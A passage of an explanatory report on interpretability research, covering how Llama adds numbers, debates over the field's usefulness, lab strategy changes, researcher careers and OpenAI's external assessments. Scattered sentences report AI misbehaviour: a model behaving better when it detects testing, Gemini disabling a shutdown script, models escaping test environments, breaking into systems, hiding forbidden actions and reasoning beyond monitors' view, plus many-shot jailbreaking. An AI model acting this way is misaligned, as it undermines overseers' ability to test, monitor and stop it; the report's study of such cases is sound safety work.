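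The two accounts may therefore describe the same neurons at different levels, but they still differ on whether the neurons are organised. The clock algorithm requires the neurons' contributions to add up to the right angle, whereas each rule in a bag of heuristics makes its own contribution. A model could also use both methods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several.

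### Newer tests

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons organised by digit. They identified neurons sensitive to the ones, tens or hundreds digit and swapped their activations between problems. For example, putting the ones-digit activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of problems for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

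The team suggests that some heuristic neurons are fragments of these digit circuits. For example, a neuron for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. But they examined only a small sample by eye, and the digit circuits together took up about 60% of the neurons in each layer they studied. The circuits also don't seem to handle carrying. When a swap in the ones should have carried a 1 to the tens, the model usually changed only the ones digit.

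*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reconciling the Technion and MIT accounts. This is the study of calendar months which found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses 28 neurons for different kinds of addition, and its authors include researchers from Northeastern, the Technion, Harvard and Stanford. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the same layer lowered it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers.

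The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own, such as a rule that responds to odd sums. But each also adds an arrow in the plane of its group's circle. For 18 + 4, the arrows of the period-5 group add up to an arrow that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. So the model finds the right angle by combining neurons that each follow a simple pattern.

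Two further results support the circle explanation. Removing only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which fits the simplified scores above, where dropping the period-2 circle reduces 95's lead over 94 from 2.88 to 0.88. When the researchers moved the result of a months question into an ordinary sum, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The circles would explain this error because the two numbers have the same position on all six, but a collection of independent rules gives no particular reason to expect an error of exactly 100.

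The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the researchers had to make the circles ten times stronger than normal to steer its answers. For this reason, Goodfire, the company that took part in the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether heuristic neurons depend on a problem's format. Three Llama models were given the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories, and a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the copied activations may have already contained the answer, so this doesn't show that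 the neurons would have computed it from the second format.

### What this means for claims about reasoning

Llama's addition neurons are general in the sense that the model uses them for sums, months, weekdays and hours. But they only handle two fairly small numbers, and Llama can add correctly and still give the wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues studied questions about months that Llama got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of their patching trials on these questions, Llama had computed the right sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into the right month.

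Queloz and Beckmann (2026) sensibly argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that saying a model understands something requires evidence that it has a sound mechanism, that it reliably uses this mechanism, and that the mechanism determines the output. By that standard, the months study supports a claim about addition within a certain range, but not the claim that Llama reasons by general algorithms.

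Models may use other methods for longer sums. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested how accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. The accuracy of two models followed a simple curve, but Gemini Pro's did so only when the prompt made it work through the digits by a fixed procedure. The researchers suspect that it otherwise uses different methods for different lengths. Training also affects which method a model learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to represent carries explicitly when trained on multiplication in a suitable format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics in large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

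### An experiment to separate the accounts

To test whether the model adds angles or relies on separate rules, researchers could move 36 one step along the period-10 circle and leave the rest of its vector unchanged. If the model adds angles, the period-10 part of the sum should also move one step, whatever the second number is. If it relies on separate rules, the size and direction of the change should vary with the second number, depending on which neurons respond. This test would separate the two accounts better than leaving some pairs of numbers out of training, because rules about last digits and ranges would cover many of the missing pairs too.

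The researchers would have to measure the change on the circle itself, because the other circles would still push the model towards 95. They should also keep the rotation at normal strength, since a tenfold increase might activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Researchers could run a second test with larger numbers. A neuron with a rule for sums between 80 and 100 should stay inactive for sums between 180 and 200, but a neuron that follows a wave with period 100 should reactivate. Llama 3 represents every number up to 999 as one token, so researchers could test all its addition neurons this way and count how many follow each pattern.

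## Should university interpretability be judged by understanding or by use?

Researchers at four universities and their collaborators have spent about three years working out how language models add two numbers. Some researchers think this work needs no further justification because it partly explains how these networks do arithmetic, which nobody knew before. Others think the field should by now have changed how people build, correct or check models.

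### Understanding as a goal

Bau describes the internal structure of deep networks as "a grand and fundamental research question with many practical implications". He also told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people are responsible for the systems they make, so they ought to be able to see how those systems work.

The neuroscience-minded researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute add that the answers may matter outside AI. Neuroscientists use the same dictionary methods as Thomas Fel, so each field could try the other's improvements. Pavlick at Brown offers mechanisms found in language models as theories of the brain for neuroscientists to test. In August 2026, professors on a panel in Boston discussed how interpretability can help the natural sciences and learn from them, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026).

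Interpretability has so far mostly borrowed from other fields. It may be able to offer them more in return by studying models trained on scientific data, which could have learned something that scientists don't yet know. Belinkov has begun to study protein language models for this reason.

Another argument is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of earlier word-vector arithmetic in today's steering vectors. In 2025 Anthropic used a steering vector to repair a safety test that had stopped working, which nobody working on word vectors in 2013 could have planned for. But the example also supports the other side, because the useful part was simple arithmetic on activations and didn't depend on a detailed account of how a network computes anything.

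### The demand for use

Belinkov is one of the field's most established researchers and one of its critics. In *AI Interpretability*, the abstract of a Harvard talk, Belinkov writes that the research has lagged behind the way people use language models and has "had little impact on shortcomings of these models". *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) describes a model that gives the length of half a decade as 2.5 years. People rely on models for complex tasks despite such mistakes, which interpretability hasn't fixed.

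In his talk, he lists scientific insight as one of three things interpretability is good for, along with fixing problems efficiently and monitoring new capabilities. His example of an insight is the "bag of heuristics" in arithmetic. But he complains that researchers have put a lot of work into simple tasks and small models. He wants AI agents to do more of that work, and he wants better algorithms and evaluations. Other researchers share this view. The ICML machine learning conference hosted a workshop called Actionable Interpretability in 2025, and Geva and her co-authors made a similar case in 2026.

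### What language researchers cite and use

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024, with Geva as last author) provides the best evidence on influence. It analyzes a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from 2018 to 2023 at two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, plus the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. It also reports a survey of 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

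Other researchers do cite this work. If you pick one interpretability paper and one machine translation paper at random from the 2023 conferences, the interpretability paper has more citations 57.1% of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability papers that year. Most of the citations came from other areas of NLP, although interpretability doesn't stand out in this respect. The survey also found influence on people's own research:

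| What interpretability does for respondents | Those who work on it | Those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents thought that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. This may be because they know the average paper, while outsiders mainly see the best ones. Respondents found the research most useful for work on bias and reasoning, but 31% said it wasn't important for engineering large language models.

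Mosbach and colleagues then examined 456 papers from outside the field that Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed new methods, so interpretability research sometimes leads to improvements. But of the 50 most cited papers outside the field, which introduced widely used models, datasets and methods, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper.

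These results are weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability than they may seem. Mosbach and colleagues count any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, including studies that only test a model's outputs. Their main examples of influence are a study of the demonstrations people put in prompts and two datasets for measuring stereotypes, none of which depends on looking inside a model. The citation data also leave out the machine learning conferences and blogs where much of the mechanistic work appears. Still, respondents often named studies of internal representations as influences on their own work. Some of that influence is on how people picture a model, and Mosbach and colleagues mention Geva's description of feed-forward layers as memories and Anthropic's term "residual stream" as examples.

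When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered wanted a more unified picture. The next most common complaints were about usefulness, improvements to models, and findings that people could act on. A study of another behaviour in another model might not satisfy either group. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected measuring the field by its impact at all.

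### From the laboratory to working tools

The clearest example of a university finding becoming a tool comes from Bau's lab. Unified Concept Editing, a method developed by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, including Bau and Belinkov, extends ROME's fact-editing formula to image generators. It edits the layers that connect the words of a prompt to the picture, and needs no new training images. The user lists which concepts to change and which to protect, and the formula computes the new weights directly. The researchers used it to reduce gender and racial bias, imitation of copyrighted work and offensive images.

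The same lab's Concept Sliders let an artist adjust one attribute of a generated picture, such as a person's age or smile, without changing the layout. The researchers built more than 50 sliders, including some that reduce visible distortions. Bau reports that the sliders became popular with artists, which makes them one of the few examples with users outside research.

Belinkov's talk gives further examples from the Technion. A model that handles both pictures and text may fail to count a zebra's legs in a photograph. His group found that different components process pictures and text, and narrowed the gap between the two with simple interventions while the model was running. In another study, they identified learned features connected with dangerous requests, such as how to make a virus, and trained the model to avoid activating them, which made it less risky while keeping it useful. REVS,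 his group's method for removing memorised personal information, is another example.

These tools show that the research can lead to something practical, but they are weaker evidence that detailed explanations are necessary. ROME works even where causal tracing finds little, so its usefulness doesn't depend on the causal tracing that motivated it. A tool also has to beat simpler alternatives, and in AxBench, prompting steered models better than all the internal methods did. Repairing the classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses is a better case for understanding, because the repair depended on interpreting the features.

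### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and uses whatever method works. They say the team changed course partly because AI had progressed quickly and created new problems to study. They add that the field's successes had come from very incomplete understanding, while anything close to full reverse engineering still seemed far away. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view of the most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

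The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and improved how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, but couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

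The team therefore recommends "proxy tasks" that researchers can attempt on today's models and that should track a more distant goal. Its main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehaviour rate on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at detecting when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the simple vector.

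Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a model's internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

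Anthropic described its own change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's first reasons concern urgency. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking",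 which its text may not reveal.

### Who will attempt full reverse engineering?

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that AI safety researchers might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, taking some generous funding with them, while others carried on because they wanted to understand the tools they use. Charities in the effective altruism movement had by then given millions of dollars in grants for this research.

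So far, the companies have turned away from a particular goal, but they still study what happens inside models. Anthropic's team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. The DeepMind team says some of the field should pursue curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much. It doesn't ask anyone to stop ambitious reverse engineering, but it thinks too many researchers choose such work because they enjoy it.

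Some researchers at companies also still aim to understand whole networks. Cammarata, at Goodfire, thinks the outlook for this is much better than people feared, and wants agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale no human team could manage. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Labelling every neuron in a very large model takes a lot of computing power, which a company is more likely to have than a university lab.

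Many university researchers never aimed at full reverse engineering. The Stanford group looks for a causal model of one task, and Belinkov wants more practical results. The DeepMind team thanks Bau and Wattenberg for comments on its essay and names Potts among those who had made similar points earlier. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, describes a programme for the 2026 ICML conference designed around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, so the disagreement extends across the whole field.

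Universities are probably best placed to do slow work that doesn't need access to the newest closed models, such as testing whether methods find known mechanisms or following how a structure forms during training. This work is also the most exposed to the companies' change of mind. The DeepMind team warns that results from GPT-2 Small and toy models may not carry over to leading models, and asks for a stronger justification for studying them. Much of the university research on circuits used such models. Saphra and Wiegreffe also noted that the field tends to follow Anthropic's lead, as it did with SAEs, so students may move to safety applications without being told to.

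### Results that would change minds

Supporters of practical work should change their minds if detailed explanations solve problems that simpler methods can't. The DeepMind team mentions a game that could test this, in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Two teams could play with the same amount of time and computing power. Both could use prompts, the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, but only the second could also trace full circuits. If the second team regularly found goals that the first missed, and its repairs still worked in new situations, reverse engineering would have been worth the extra effort. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they would welcome a complicated method that passed such a test.

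Research can be interesting without having applications, but scientific understanding should carry over to new cases. Before examining a new model's internals, researchers could write down which mechanisms they expect from earlier work, such as facts about a subject accumulating at its tokens or numbers being represented on circles, and what should happen when they intervene on them. They could then compare their predictions with those of someone who knows only the model's behaviour. If the researchers' predictions were no better across several models, their earlier work would have described particular networks without teaching them much about networks in general.

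The claim about other sciences needs its own test. Pavlick's idea of looking for a language model's operations in brain recordings would work, provided that existing theories don't already predict the same pattern. One successful prediction would be stronger evidence than many similarities noticed after the recordings were analyzed. If such predictions kept failing, universities could still study networks for their own sake, but they should stop promising funders that the results will help explain the brain.

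## Researchers who moved between universities and AI companies

Several researchers behind well-known university results, such as the geographic map found inside Llama, the directions that represent truth, and distributed alignment search (DAS), have since left for companies or nonprofits. Marks, Lindsey, Wu and Geiger describe their university years on their websites. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, has profiles of Wes Gurnee, Joshua Engels and Sarah Schwettmann, and Bau's CV lists the current jobs of his former postdocs. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* presents three of the company's researchers, who come from Stanford, Brown and Harvard.

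| Researcher | At a university | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Marks | Postdoc with Bau at Northeastern | Leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team |
| Wes Gurnee | PhD at MIT, partly with Tegmark | Anthropic's interpretability team |
| Jack Lindsey | PhD in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia | Leads Anthropic's "model psych" team |
| Joshua Engels | PhD student in Tegmark's group at MIT | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |
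| Zhengxuan Wu | PhD at Stanford (2026) | Interpretability at Google DeepMind |
| Atticus Geiger | PhD at Stanford (2023) | Head of a nonprofit research group, then Goodfire |
| Jack Merullo | PhD student with Pavlick at Brown | Goodfire |
| Ekdeep Singh Lubana | Researcher at Harvard's Center for Brain Science | Goodfire |
| Chris Wendler | Postdoc with Bau at Northeastern | Research scientist at the AI company World Labs |
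| Sarah Schwettmann | PhD, then research scientist, at MIT | Co-founder and chief scientist of Transluce, a nonprofit |

### What moved with them

Marks finished a Harvard doctorate in pure mathematics in May 2023 and then joined Bau's lab. The classifier he and his colleagues repaired there had performed well by relying on gender. His team at Anthropic works on the same problem in language models, whose good behaviour can also have a bad cause. According to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, the team wants to judge models by whether the processes behind their behaviour are suspicious. It tries to detect lies that are hard to recognise from a model's inputs and outputs. It also tries methods that don't examine the model's internals, such as better ways of questioning it, so Marks seems to have carried over the problem from Bau's lab more than any particular technique.

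In October 2023, as he was finishing his Stanford doctorate, Geiger used a grant from Open Philanthropy to start a remote research group, which also offered internships to students in other countries. In autumn 2025, when he was at Goodfire, he gave a guest lecture in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford. He taught interchange interventions and DAS, both of which he had helped develop there as a student. He used his last example, the "lookback" mechanism that language models use to track what characters believe, to show how to design the inputs for a swap, which is often the hardest part of such an experiment.

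Merullo's lecture in the same course grew out of a question from his time at Brown, where he had found that two different tasks shared 25 attention heads. He now looks for "computational motifs", small procedures that recur across models, tasks and circuits. Induction heads are the classic example. Nobody knows how many motifs there are, but if there are only a few dozen, researchers could understand a new circuit mostly by recognising its parts.

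Lubana spoke about a "model systems" approach inspired by neuroscience. His case study covered in-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt full of examples of bad behaviour leads a model to produce similar behaviour. He explained both by changes in the model's representations as it reads the prompt. This continues his work with the Harvard groups, which criticised sparse autoencoders for not accounting for such changes.

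Other researchers brought less from their earlier work. For his doctorate, Lindsey studied how changes in the connections between neurons allow an animal to learn. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, a podcast interview by his father, Lindsey (2026) says he isn't sure that studying brains qualified him to study language models. He left neuroscience largely because the experiments were too hard, and language models remove most of the practical limits on experiments. But he kept the habit of asking how large numbers of simple units together produce a behaviour.

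Engels changed subjects when he moved from MIT to Google DeepMind. At MIT he studied how language models represent the days of the week as arranged in a circle, and he now works on the later stages of training and on stress tests of whether models behave as intended. He also helped write the essay in which DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse engineering models.

Researchers have also brought questions from the AI safety community into universities. Gurnee joined MATS as a doctoral student in the winter of 2022–23, and Neel Nanda supervised his work there on separating concepts that a model stores in superposition. Gurnee then returned to MIT and finished his doctorate with Tegmark, the mathematician Dimitris Bertsimas and researchers from later MATS cohorts. Marks was in the summer 2022 cohort, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*, before he joined Bau's lab. Both joined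 the safety community before a university interpretability group, so describing their later jobs simply as companies hiring from universities would be misleading.

### Moves into universities, and people with two jobs

Mor Geva was at Google DeepMind when she and her colleagues published their 2023 study of how models recall facts. By January 2025 she was at Tel Aviv University, the affiliation she gives in the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Naomi Saphra worked at Google, Facebook and the startup MosaicML before becoming a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, according to The Transmitter's *Naomi Saphra*. She joined the Boston University faculty in 2026.

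Aaron Mueller, who led the shared benchmark MIB, went from a postdoc with Bau to a professorship at Boston University. He is one of two interpretability researchers who joined the university from others nearby. Bau's lab has also hired from Europe. Gabriele Sarti, who helped write the European primer on the insides of transformers, is now a postdoc there. Wendler led the Lausanne study of whether Llama uses English internally before he joined the lab, where his work included protein-folding models.

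Belinkov spent the 2025–26 academic year as a visiting scholar at the Kempner Institute. Lang (2025), in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, reports that Belinkov was looking forward to working with people who study natural intelligence.

Others hold two posts at once. The Davis Institute for AI's *Ellie Pavlick* (2026) lists Pavlick as an assistant professor at Brown and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped show that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for many tasks, is an assistant professor at Berkeley and the chief executive of Transluce, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Students keep their adviser under such arrangements but may get less of the adviser's time. A joint post can also create a conflict of interest if the professor's academic work bears on the company's products.

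### The New England workshop

People from universities and companies meet each August at the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), a one-day event in Boston. Bau and Tegmark were the senior organisers of the first workshop, held at Northeastern on 19 August 2024, according to NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024). The student organisers included Kenneth Li of Harvard, who had led the Othello study, and Eric Michaud of MIT, who had proposed the quantization model.

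The workshop stayed at Northeastern in 2025. The programme included talks, posters, a session on the shared service NDIF and its software, and several rounds of matching people into research teams. NEMI (2025) lists four keynote speakers: Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT, Mueller, Lubana (then at Harvard) and Lee Sharkey of Goodfire. By December, Lubana was also at Goodfire.

Boston University took over in 2026. It reports that the workshop on 14 August received more than 100 submissions and drew nearly 300 people, some from California, the UK and the Netherlands. The sponsors were the company Goodfire and the Enigma Project, a Stanford initiative in computational neuroscience and AI. Academics decided the content. According to NEMI (2026), the senior programme committee consisted of Mueller, Saphra and Mark Crovella from Boston University and Rott Shaham from MIT. The workshop particularly encourages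 submissions from graduate students in the region, so it is presumably also a good place for sponsors to recruit.

### A drain or an exchange?

Universities are arguably losing out from these moves. The people in the table led or co-led much of the work on truth, maps, circuits, causal abstraction and the geometry of features. Each might have trained students at a university, but a researcher at a company usually can't supervise a doctorate or choose a problem that may take five years. Students who expect to work for a company afterwards may also choose topics that companies want, and companies' priorities have recently moved towards immediate safety work.

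Nobody in the table is known to have given up a professorship. Most left a doctorate or a postdoc, which are temporary posts, and there are far fewer professorships than people who finish doctorates. Bau's CV names three former postdocs, of whom one became a professor and two went to companies. It also names three current postdocs and a fourth due to start in October 2026, so departures haven't emptied the lab. Some professors do leave, at least temporarily, as Goodfire says its team includes "professors on leave".

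These few known careers are not a representative sample, because researchers with famous results get more job offers and their moves are easier to trace than those of people who left the field. A proper count would have to include everyone who finished a doctorate or postdoc in these groups over several years, and record where they went, whether they still publish, and whether outsiders can check their work. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the groups are losing people faster than they can replace them.

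There is better evidence that people keep working together after they move. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had 29 authors, including Bau, Tegmark, Wattenberg and Geva among the nine at universities, and Lindsey and Nanda among those at companies. Two of them, Sharkey and Geiger, joined Goodfire later that year. In March 2025, Bau wrote a policy paper for the White House with Schwettmann, Tom McGrath of Goodfire and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and the next month he gave talks to Anthropic's interpretability team and at Transluce. Goodfire's researchers have since worked with four universities on the study of addition and calendar months. Lubana's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Ekdeep Singh*, lists Goodfire and includes his temporal sparse autoencoders for download.

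It is harder to show that academic standards spread through researchers moving to companies. Goodfire tested its descriptions of neurons on new text, as a careful university group would, instead of just showing good examples. But companies were running such tests before Goodfire hired these researchers, so the hires may not be the reason.

The other supposed benefit is access to the most advanced models. Lindsey says anyone could in principle do the same experiments on an open model, and NDIF gives universities shared access to large ones. Access matters more for questions about a particular closed model. Lindsey's team looks inside new Claude models while Anthropic tests them for safety. During testing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview hacked its way out of its test environment and posted material on the public internet. Only people with access to that version could look for the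 cause in its activations.

### What OpenAI allowed outsiders to see

In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders some of this access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the evaluators Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR. Goodfire and Transluce employ several people from the university groups, though none of the four evaluators is a university.

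Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

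The conditions limit Transluce's independence in some ways and protect it in others. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased OpenAI models. But Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, controls the rest of the report, and can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

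Goodfire has a different agreement with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Only Goodfire's agreement clearly covers the internals that mechanistic interpretability needs. Transluce's published terms mention reasoning, tests and transcripts, but not activations. Bau and Tegmark had helped write a 2024 paper arguing that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. For now, Goodfire will examine the inside of OpenAI's models most closely, but it will report mainly to OpenAI.

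Goodfire also has ties to more than one AI company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes it as backed by Anthropic and reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with it several times over the summer as their staff tried to explain the security breaches. Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. This suggests some independence, but Goodfire may still want further work from OpenAI and so have a reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI's rules for assessors, which include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, may reduce this problem.

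Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

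Agreements like these let academics get closer to the most advanced models by working through an outside organisation, without joining the company that builds them. But the terms would be awkward for a doctoral student, who has to publish a thesis that others can check. Under Transluce's terms, a student who found an important mechanism in an unreleased model couldn't publish it. Transluce has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI granted or refused, and the two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.
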